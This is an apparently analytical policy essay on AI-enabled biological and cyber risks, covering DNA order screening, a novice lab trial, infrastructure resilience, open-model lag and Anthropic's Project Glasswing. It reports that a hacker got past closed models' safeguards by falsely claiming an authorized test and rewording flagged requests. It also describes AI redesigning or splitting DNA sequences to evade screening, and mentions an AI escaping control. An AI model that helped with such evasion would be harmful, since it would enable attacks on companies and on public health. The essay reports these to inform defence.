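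Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how these companies screen orders. They compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. After a worrying match, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. AI could weaken this check by redesigning a dangerous sequence so that it works the same way but no longer resembles the original. It could also help someone split a sequence into pieces that look harmless separately.

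Screening DNA orders is only as effective as the least careful supplier. If ten companies each catch a dangerous order 95 percent of the time, and their checks are independent, an attacker who tries all ten has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one order through. If one company does not screen at all, the attacker only has to find it. Companies could lower the attacker's chances by warning one another about suspicious customers.

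In the United States, screening began as a voluntary practice and is only partly a legal duty:

- *Industry practice.* Many suppliers follow a common protocol through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Gammack, whose own company makes synthetic DNA, calls this largely an honor system, because a supplier that skips the check may win the order. A legal duty would also bind his competitors, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the incentive he describes is real.
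- *Federal policy.* According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the executive branch has designed a workable system for federally funded science. The organization wants Congress to cover everyone else.
- *The screening standard.* On October 13, 2026, the federal standard was due to shift from what a sequence resembles to what it does. This addresses the problem of redesigned sequences, but function is harder to judge than resemblance. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported eleven days earlier that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised.
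- *Bills.* Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* summarizes a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The Commerce Department would have to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. A California bill seeks similar rules within the state.

Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening, as Hopkins (2026) describes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. She argues that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell in the United States. But that would give suppliers that do not need American customers no reason to screen.

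DNA screening also does not stop an attacker who steals a live pathogen or collects one from nature, so governments need to control dangerous samples and specialized equipment too. These controls burden legitimate scientists, but they do not depend on keeping AI models secret.

### Biological attack: the novice trial

AI might also make up for an attacker's lack of skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked in a fully equipped laboratory without human guidance. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The tasks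 followed the steps a scientist would take to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI seemed to help more with the individual tasks. About 69 percent of the AI group grew the cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

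The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues expected about 19 percent of people to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. So few succeeded in either group that a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

AI helped far more with work done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. One likely reason for the gap is that much of the difficulty of laboratory work is in handling cells and equipment. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

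The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and some of its findings will become outdated sooner than others. When participants tried to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. A better model could correct those errors without the user becoming more skilled. Sterile technique may be harder to teach through a chatbot. But people are also learning to use AI better, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

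Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work in eight weeks. It does not show that current models would fail to do so, and it does not cover trained biologists, whom the trial excluded.

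The five people who succeeded with only the internet show that lack of experience does not stop everyone, which strengthens the case for controlling materials and equipment. A real attack would have been harder, because they had a furnished laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret or carry out the whole project.

### Biological attack: detection and treatment

If a biological attack succeeds, detecting the outbreak early limits its spread. For example, if cases double every four days, health officials who notice the outbreak 12 days sooner will face an eighth as many cases when they begin tracing contacts and isolating patients. The same surveillance also detects natural epidemics.

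Stockpiles help people survive while researchers work on a treatment. A vaccine made in advance is useful only if planners have guessed roughly which pathogen will appear, and an attacker who can alter a virus may produce one they didn't expect. Broad-spectrum countermeasures, such as respirators, air filters and drugs that act on whole families of viruses, are meant to work against many pathogens. Protective equipment is the safer investment for now because it already exists and works even when the virus hasn't been identified.

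Preparations on paper can still fail in practice. The Australian assessment gives the country full marks for real-time disease surveillance and reporting. But it cites a warning that stockpiles are "generally too small" and a survey in which only two of six Queensland hospitals had held chemical or biological training in the previous year.

AI could also help defenders by speeding up the search for medicines. However, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Even if AI found drugs faster, they would still take time to test and manufacture. Defenses that do not require a new drug, such as screening and protective equipment, therefore deserve priority.

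### Essential services: attacks and failures

A town can lose its water supply because someone used AI to attack the utility, or because an AI system the utility relied on stopped working. These problems need partly different solutions. An attacker looks for the weakest point, so the utility must find and fix flaws and detect intruders. An AI system's failure may affect every user of the same product at once, so the utility needs a way to keep running that does not depend on the same model, cloud provider or power supply.

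Protection against attacks can even make failures worse. Gandhi and colleagues recall that in July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's software, which organizations had installed to keep attackers out, disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and telecommunications. The losses exceeded one billion Australian dollars. Similarly, a power company that replaced its night shift with an AI monitor might catch more intruders but have nobody on hand when the monitor failed.

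Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky focus on this dependence in *Load-Bearing* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They point out that power companies increasingly use AI to manage the grid, while AI itself needs electricity, water, data centers and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable some of the tools used to restore power. They also expect AI to displace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in.

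The Carnegie agenda is to apply established practices for introducing new technology into critical systems, and to do so now. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks since. Pendleton and colleagues fear that operators will repeat this mistake with AI and find it too expensive to correct. They address their advice to businesses and to federal and state governments. Operators that delay adopting AI until they have a backup will lose some of its benefits in the meantime, so the agenda conflicts somewhat with calls to spread AI quickly.

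Estonia suffered a national-scale cyberattack in 2007. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out a doctrine based on the country's experience since then. It was written by a working group of officials, academics and business people, whose lead author works for a technology company with a public-sector business. The group notes that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use in an attack fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. They think no state can keep out every attacker, so they aim to stop a successful attack from becoming a national crisis.

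Their first step is to designate a "Minimum Viable State". This is the handful of functions whose loss would harm life, the financial system, public order or the workings of the state. The government would rehearse a fallback for each one. The doctrine has five further parts:

1. Harden the digital services on which other services rely for trust.
2. Set enforceable security standards, with a regulator able to suspend an unsafe service or force it into fallback mode.
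3. Give defenders legal authority in advance to act within hours, subject to later review.
4. Train a reserve that includes students and ordinary citizens.
5. Tell the public about attacks promptly, since attackers often want to destroy trust in the government.

A government that designates some functions as essential has to admit that it cannot protect everything equally. But essential functions depend on others that may not be on the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because road and rail problems kept airline employees from getting to work. A useful list would have to include such dependencies, so it would not stay short.

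A rehearsed fallback is useful against both attacks and failures, and it would also help if the authorities had to switch AI off themselves. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that society needs to withstand the harm from its own emergency measures, such as shutting down infrastructure to contain an AI system that has escaped control. Officials would find it much easier to order a shutdown if hospitals could keep working through it.

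The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), released in late November, announces a coordinated program that includes modernizing federal systems. Newer systems are usually easier to patch, which helps against attackers, but they will help against failures only if agencies can still work without them.

### "Uneven and largely untested"

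The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated media are at an early stage. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI risks, and their reasons for optimism come mainly from other fields, such as disaster planning and public health. The report draws on more than 100 experts, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. Two supporters of the resilience agenda also worked on it, Kapoor as a member of the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

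Funding is part of the problem because resilience benefits everyone a little, so each company or agency has a reason to leave the cost to others. The British government's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems. By comparison, private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes the pledge covers.

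A real test would show how a defense performs when something goes wrong, and the people running the defense could fail it. For DNA screening, authorized testers could place disguised orders with every supplier, including sequences that AI had redesigned, then count how many orders got through and how many legitimate customers the checks delayed. For disease surveillance, testers could add invented cases to the data without warning and time the response. A water utility could switch off its AI on a day its staff did not expect, with engineers ready to intervene, and measure how long the service lasted. Outsiders should set the pass mark beforehand and publish the result. Opinion surveys are a poor substitute because they measure what people believe about preparedness. The *International AI Safety Report*'s chart of readiness for cyberattacks on infrastructure, for example, shows the beliefs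 of 409 people in 57 countries.

A successful drill would not prove that a particular measure had helped. To test the measure, a government could introduce it in stages, choosing at random which hospitals or utilities receive it first, and compare their performance with that of the ones still waiting. It could not test a whole catastrophe this way. Because several crises may happen at once, it could also combine drills, for instance by shutting down a hospital's computer systems during a simulated epidemic.

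Real attacks will also provide some evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the response to cyberthreats after the release of Anthropic's Mythos model as preparation for more capable systems to come. Governments can learn from that response only if they know how well each organization had prepared. If they record now which hospitals have working backups and up-to-date software, they can later see which of those preparations reduced the damage.

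## Can defenders use the delay before dangerous capabilities spread?

### The timing condition

Toner's adaptation buffer, the time available to prepare for a dangerous capability, has two parts. The warning time runs from a credible forecast to the first frontier model with the capability. The lag runs from that model to the point where anyone can download an equivalent or use one cheaply. A defense arrives in time only if:

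implementation time ≤ warning time + lag

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Researchers forecast that AI will soon be able to break into a common type of hospital computer system, and six months later a frontier model can do it. Open-weight models catch up five months after that, so the hospitals have 11 months from the forecast to prepare. If replacing the system takes 18 months, they will be exposed for seven months.

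Toner wants to lengthen both parts of the buffer. For earlier warning, she favors trials in which AI companies measure how much their models would help someone make a biological weapon. For a longer lag, she favors limited delays before equivalents of a new frontier model become openly available. In the illustration, seven more months of warning or lag would protect the hospitals, as would a way to finish the upgrade in 11 months.

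The condition assumes that work begins as soon as the warning comes. If the hospitals spend five months getting the money approved, they are exposed for 12 months instead of seven.

A month of warning before a dangerous model exists is also sometimes less useful to defenders than a month of lag before its capabilities spread. A hospital can replace old equipment or rehearse its backup procedures during the warning period, but a software company that wants to use the new model to search its own code has to wait until the model exists and the developer grants access. The company therefore has to do nearly all of that work during the lag. Toner accepts that defenders can sometimes use the newest models against attackers who have older ones, but she treats this as one part of the strategy. Her other suggestions for cybersecurity include training infrastructure operators and planning how the economy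 would recover from a major attack, neither of which requires a frontier model.

Nobody can predict exactly when the buffer will end. Toner warns that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already publicly available models much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no buffer for that capability.

### How far behind are open models?

Most estimates from 2026 put open models four to seven months behind the frontier. In May, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the lag for open models in general was about four months. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

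A newer figure is at the top of AISI's range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's index of cyber ability. The index and AISI's tests measure somewhat different things, so this does not show that the gap has widened again.

The lag also varies by task. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open model released in late January 2026. Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with two closed models only one or two months older, but it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Its successor, Kimi K3, shows the same weakness. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest frontier models.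 (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) An organization worried about routine break-ins therefore has less time than one worried about attacks that require new discoveries.

Some attackers do not need to wait for an open model. Uren recounts how a young man in Addis Ababa used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both closed models, to hack at least 14 companies. He told the models he was carrying out an authorized security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got those requests through by rewording them. He was not a skilled hacker, and he edited his résumé on the server he used for the attacks.

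In practice, then, the delay ends when the public can either download a capable model or talk their way past a hosted model's safeguards. This supports restricting who can use a new model at all, at least briefly, because someone with access may defeat its safeguards with a plausible story. Neither safeguards nor access restrictions do much about governments that can build their own models. Most of the assessments cited in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggest that China either already has similar capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

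### How much warning do tests give?

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of them. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

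Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took about 43 hours and cost $429.

There are good reasons not to read this as a forecast of what would happen to a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several:

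- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond.
- It was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

Other features of the test may have led AISI to underestimate the models. A bigger budget, better supporting software or a human partner could have improved their performance, and AISI describes its findings as a lower bound on what the models can do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

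For the adaptation buffer, the timing matters more than the score. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the range, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The pace surprised the institute. Officials can learn from a test like this that a capability has arrived, but they get no warning if one model always fails and the next always succeeds. To give warning, a test has to measure partial progress while models are still some way from complete success.

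If AISI's range of four to seven months also applies to the ability to solve Zero Energy, open models would gain that ability between April and July 2027, counting from the December announcement. Most organizations could change their passwords and access rules by then, but few could replace an industrial control system.

### Who got early access in 2026?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company instead started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations the model so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar. The first group included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. The News International's *Project Glasswing explained* reports that Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits.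 It also quotes Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, saying the world should prepare for such abilities to be broadly available in "6, 12, 24 months."

This is defensive diffusion, meaning an effort to get AI tools and protective measures to defenders before attackers have equal capabilities. Anthropic widened access over the following months:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they received |
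|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organizations, many of them large American technology companies | Mythos Preview itself |
| June | About 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and health-care organizations | Mythos Preview itself, after meeting security requirements |
| August | Business customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security | Results from Mythos 5, the next model, without direct use of it |
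| October | Volunteers and companies maintaining important open-source software, if Anthropic accepted them | Free scans and reports that no person had checked |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the June expansion, predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organizations had them at the time.

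The August arrangement was meant to reach more defenders without giving attackers the same help. Customers see what the model has found but cannot give it instructions directly (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). This makes misuse harder, but it also prevents customers from investigating problems in their own way. By November, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

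OpenAI also limited its strongest cyber models at first. According to CSIS, leading American developers previewed models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber only with industry and government users they trusted, an arrangement known as trusted access. In June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet, a program to improve the security of open-source software.

On June 2, the American government issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to CSIS, the order calls for a 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. It also begins to make the executive branch a clearinghouse that would share security guidance and help decide which flaws to fix first. The review helps defenders only if they learn what the model can do, or get to use it, before everyone else. Even then, it would cut the hospitals' exposure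 in the earlier illustration only from seven months to six. The order also cannot delay an open model published by a Chinese company.

Later that month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats." Uren takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think governments can keep these capabilities away from attackers. He wants policymakers to prepare for a world where anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to spend less effort on guardrails and export bans. His conclusion fits a fixed capability such as Mythos 5's, but it does not rule out briefly holding back each new model.

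### How many flaws did defenders fix?

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs services that many websites depend on, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older Anthropic model.

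Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Human reviewers had examined 1,752 of those rated serious. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75.

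Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were recent, and the usual practice is to allow 90 days before making a flaw public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, also already had too much to do, and several asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average includes only the flaws that maintainers fixed.

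More time has helped only somewhat. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

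Maintainers had therefore fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some of those reports were new, so it is fairer to look only at the older ones. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities. Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39 percent of them after more than five months. The true figure is uncertain because Anthropic misses some fixes and some reports were mistaken or duplicates.

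According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered some of its totals in November after finding that many of its bug reports were duplicates. Each duplicate may have taken up some of a maintainer's time.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, draws a harsher conclusion. It counts only 217 fixes, the number marked in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. Between September 8 and November 2, the ledger gained just 15 fixes while Anthropic's total of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000. The 629 on the dashboard is Anthropic's own count of the fixes it knows about, which outsiders cannot easily check. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain unfixed.

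VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it competes for attention in this market. Its second finding is that attackers were known to have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number might equally mean that the fixes came in time, or that nobody has yet noticed other attacks.

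In October, Anthropic responded to the shortage of reviewers by letting maintainers receive reports directly from the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version and found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but already known or duplicated, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, said the reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

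By contrast, curl's maintainers, who look after a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess nine, by VulnCheck's count. One possible reason for the difference is that a real bug may be of no use to an attacker, and maintainers know best how people use their software. The service may also give little help to the projects that need it most, because Anthropic intends it for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

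Companies that own their code did much better. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its customers used a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. They could change their own software without waiting for a volunteer, and they had staff to do it. This suggests that the shortage is largely one of paid labor, which governments and technology companies could help address. Anthropic has since announced a $35 million fund (2026) for open-source security, although The Next Web notes that it consists of credits. These pay for more AI use, which helps write fixes, but not for maintainers' salaries.

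A patch protects users only once they install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed when the software's maintainers have released a patch, though it acknowledges that users may not have installed it. Neither Anthropic's dashboard nor VulnCheck's count measures how long patches took to reach users, which is the most important number for judging Project Glasswing. The industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the flaw's details, to give users time to update. That may be enough for a phone that updates itself overnight, but not for a hospital scanner that needs a visit from the manufacturer.

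### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight Institute bases its optimism on the precedent of automated bug-finding tools. They ask why language models should require extraordinary restrictions when the software industry has already absorbed those tools. They add that organizations concerned with defense paid for much of the earlier work.

Mythos Preview, however, found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, that millions of automated tests had missed. Because language models can find flaws that older testing tools overlook, the industry may not absorb them as easily as it absorbed those tools. But the discovery also helped defenders, who had been running the vulnerable software without knowing it.

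In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and he criticizes Anthropic for asking the public to trust data it will not release. If he is right, attackers could already have found many of the same flaws with other models, and withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders little extra time. Mozilla's tenfold increase is evidence against him, but Mozilla used the two models on different versions of Firefox, so it was not a controlled test. AISI's ranges show large differences between models under similar conditions, but they test breaking into networks rather than finding flaws in code.

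Defenders have the clearest advantage with new software, because a company can find and fix flaws in its code before release, when attackers can't yet exploit them. Many Glasswing partners now check their code this way. If all software were new and every maker did this, Narayanan and Kapoor would probably be right that better tools help defenders more than attackers. But programmers increasingly use AI to write code, and CSIS cites warnings that AI-generated code contains new vulnerabilities in more than 10 percent of cases.

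For software already in use, attackers have the easier task. In *Scaling Intelligence*, Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that defenders must close every path into a system while attackers need only one. If a utility fixes 45 of 50 serious flaws, an attacker may still be able to use any of the remaining five. Nguyen adds that organizations designed their procedures for patching and buying software around the pace of human work. With AI, people can now find a flaw much faster than an organization can approve the purchase of replacement software.

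Anthropic accepts a version of this criticism. It expects AI to produce much more secure software eventually, but says the present is a dangerous period when flaws are quick to find and slow to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect trouble during the transition, and they call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government systems. They would also extend bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, beyond technology companies' products. The two sides disagree less about the long-term balance between attack and defense than about how much damage might occur during the transition and whether temporarily restricting models would reduce that damage.

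Selective access also creates a fairness problem. The first Glasswing partners were mostly large American companies, which already had some of the world's best security teams. Anthropic's later plans involve working with the United States and allied governments. A small water utility, or a hospital in a country outside that group, has fewer experts and older equipment but could not use the model on its own systems.

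A reasonable defense of starting with large companies is that it probably protects the most people for each hour of an expert's time. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who updates the browser benefits, including people in countries where nobody has access to Mythos. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organizations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

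This defense is weaker for local systems. A water company may run control software that its supplier adapted for one plant, and patches for Firefox or Windows won't fix that software. CSIS wants Congress to fund security work by utilities, small businesses and open-source projects, and technology companies to share tools and expertise with them. Anthropic added power and water organizations in June. In October, it announced a program for operators of critical infrastructure, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026). The help reached many of these operators months after it reached Microsoft, even though they take longer to make changes. Based on timing alone, the slowest organizations should have received help first.

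Both sides could cite events from the autumn. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical flaw disclosures that people began calling "Black October." He writes that this was when the cyber risks of AI started to materialize, but he also sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to patch the internet. October was six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, about when the lag Barry estimated would end. The timing does not show that open models were responsible, because defenders also disclose more flaws when they search harder. To tell the two explanations apart, investigators would need to know how often attackers had used a flaw before its fix was available.

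Defenders who cannot finish a long upgrade in time can still look for faster protective measures. After the Zero Energy result, Haigh advised British organizations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also told them to remove internet access from systems that don't need it and to take old systems they cannot patch or monitor offline. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace a scanner might be able to disconnect it from the internet in an afternoon. The hospital would lose remote maintenance and perhaps the ability to send images to other hospitals, and its staff would need another way to do both until the replacement arrived.

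## Do open models make societies safer or more exposed?

A small water utility that cannot join Anthropic's program can still download an open-weight model and use it to search its own software for flaws, but a criminal can use the same model to find flaws to exploit. Narayanan and Kapoor support open releases for several reasons, some better supported by evidence than others.

### The case for open release

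Open models are already good enough for professional defensive work, and defenders can use them without anyone's permission. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for public download. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so it turned to open ones. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* describes how the security firm Tenzai used open models from the Chinese company Z.ai to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies.

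Some safety research also requires access to a model's weights. AISI says this includes part of its own work on model transparency. A closed developer can give outside researchers access, but it chooses which ones.

Open weights make users less dependent on a few suppliers. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. Days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company an unpublished letter requiring an export license before any foreign person could use either model. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that complying was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both. Fable returned on July 1, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A foreign hospital that had built a service on Fable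 would have lost access to the model for almost three weeks. Nobody can switch off a model the hospital has downloaded, although it would still need the developer for better versions.

Open models also lower prices, because any company with servers can offer them to customers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that this competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing. One of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Low prices help criminals as much as they help schools with small security budgets.

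The last argument concerns monoculture, in which many products rely on the same model and share its flaws. Suppose each model has a 10 percent chance every year of failing in a way that disables all the hospitals using it. If 100 hospitals use the same model, there is a 10 percent chance that all of them fail together. If they divide evenly among four models that fail independently, that chance falls to 0.01 percent, while the chance that at least 25 fail rises from 10 to 34 percent. The average stays at ten hospitals a year. Accepting more frequent small failures to make a total failure far less likely is usually worthwhile, because patients can go to another hospital if one is still working.

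However, open release does not guarantee variety. Roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face are built on Alibaba's open Qwen models, according to National Law Review. A flaw in Qwen could carry over to many of them, and Alibaba cannot force a fix onto copies that other people run. Developers also train models on each other's outputs, so models from different companies may share weaknesses. Hospitals would be better protected if they had several independent suppliers, open or closed, and could switch between them.

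### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that policymakers should ask about marginal risk. This is the danger an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Their framework has six steps:

1. *Identify the threat.* Say who might attack whom, by what means and with what resources.
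2. *Assess the existing risk.* Find out how often such attacks succeed without open models.
3. *Assess the existing defenses.* Find out what already stops them.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Compare what an attacker can do with the open model and without it.
5. *Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk.* Defenders may be able to adapt existing measures, or use the same model.
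6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Say what would change the conclusion.

In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that existing research was too weak to establish how much open models add to the risk from threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Many studies had shown that a model could produce something dangerous but had not checked whether an attacker could easily have got it elsewhere.

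### What government evaluators found in 2026

The evidence on hacking has improved. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2 in July, and AISI tested it alongside DeepSeek V4-Pro. The two institutes also jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first to complete, and ExploitBench, 41 tasks based on flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser.

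| Open model | Hacking ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | About equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on short tasks | Refused a few tasks, but complied when testers tried again |
| GLM-5.2 | About equal to Opus 4.6 on short tasks; reached step 11 of 32 in The Last Ones on average | Helped develop attacks; blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models |
| Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 on average and completed the network in one of ten attempts | Did not stop it from attempting attacks |

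The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, but UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the safeguards that the public versions keep. The comparison therefore shows the gap in ability, and the gap in what an ordinary criminal can obtain may be smaller. The hacker in Addis Ababa showed that a plausible story can sometimes defeat a closed model's safeguards, but a criminal with an open model can remove its safeguards completely.

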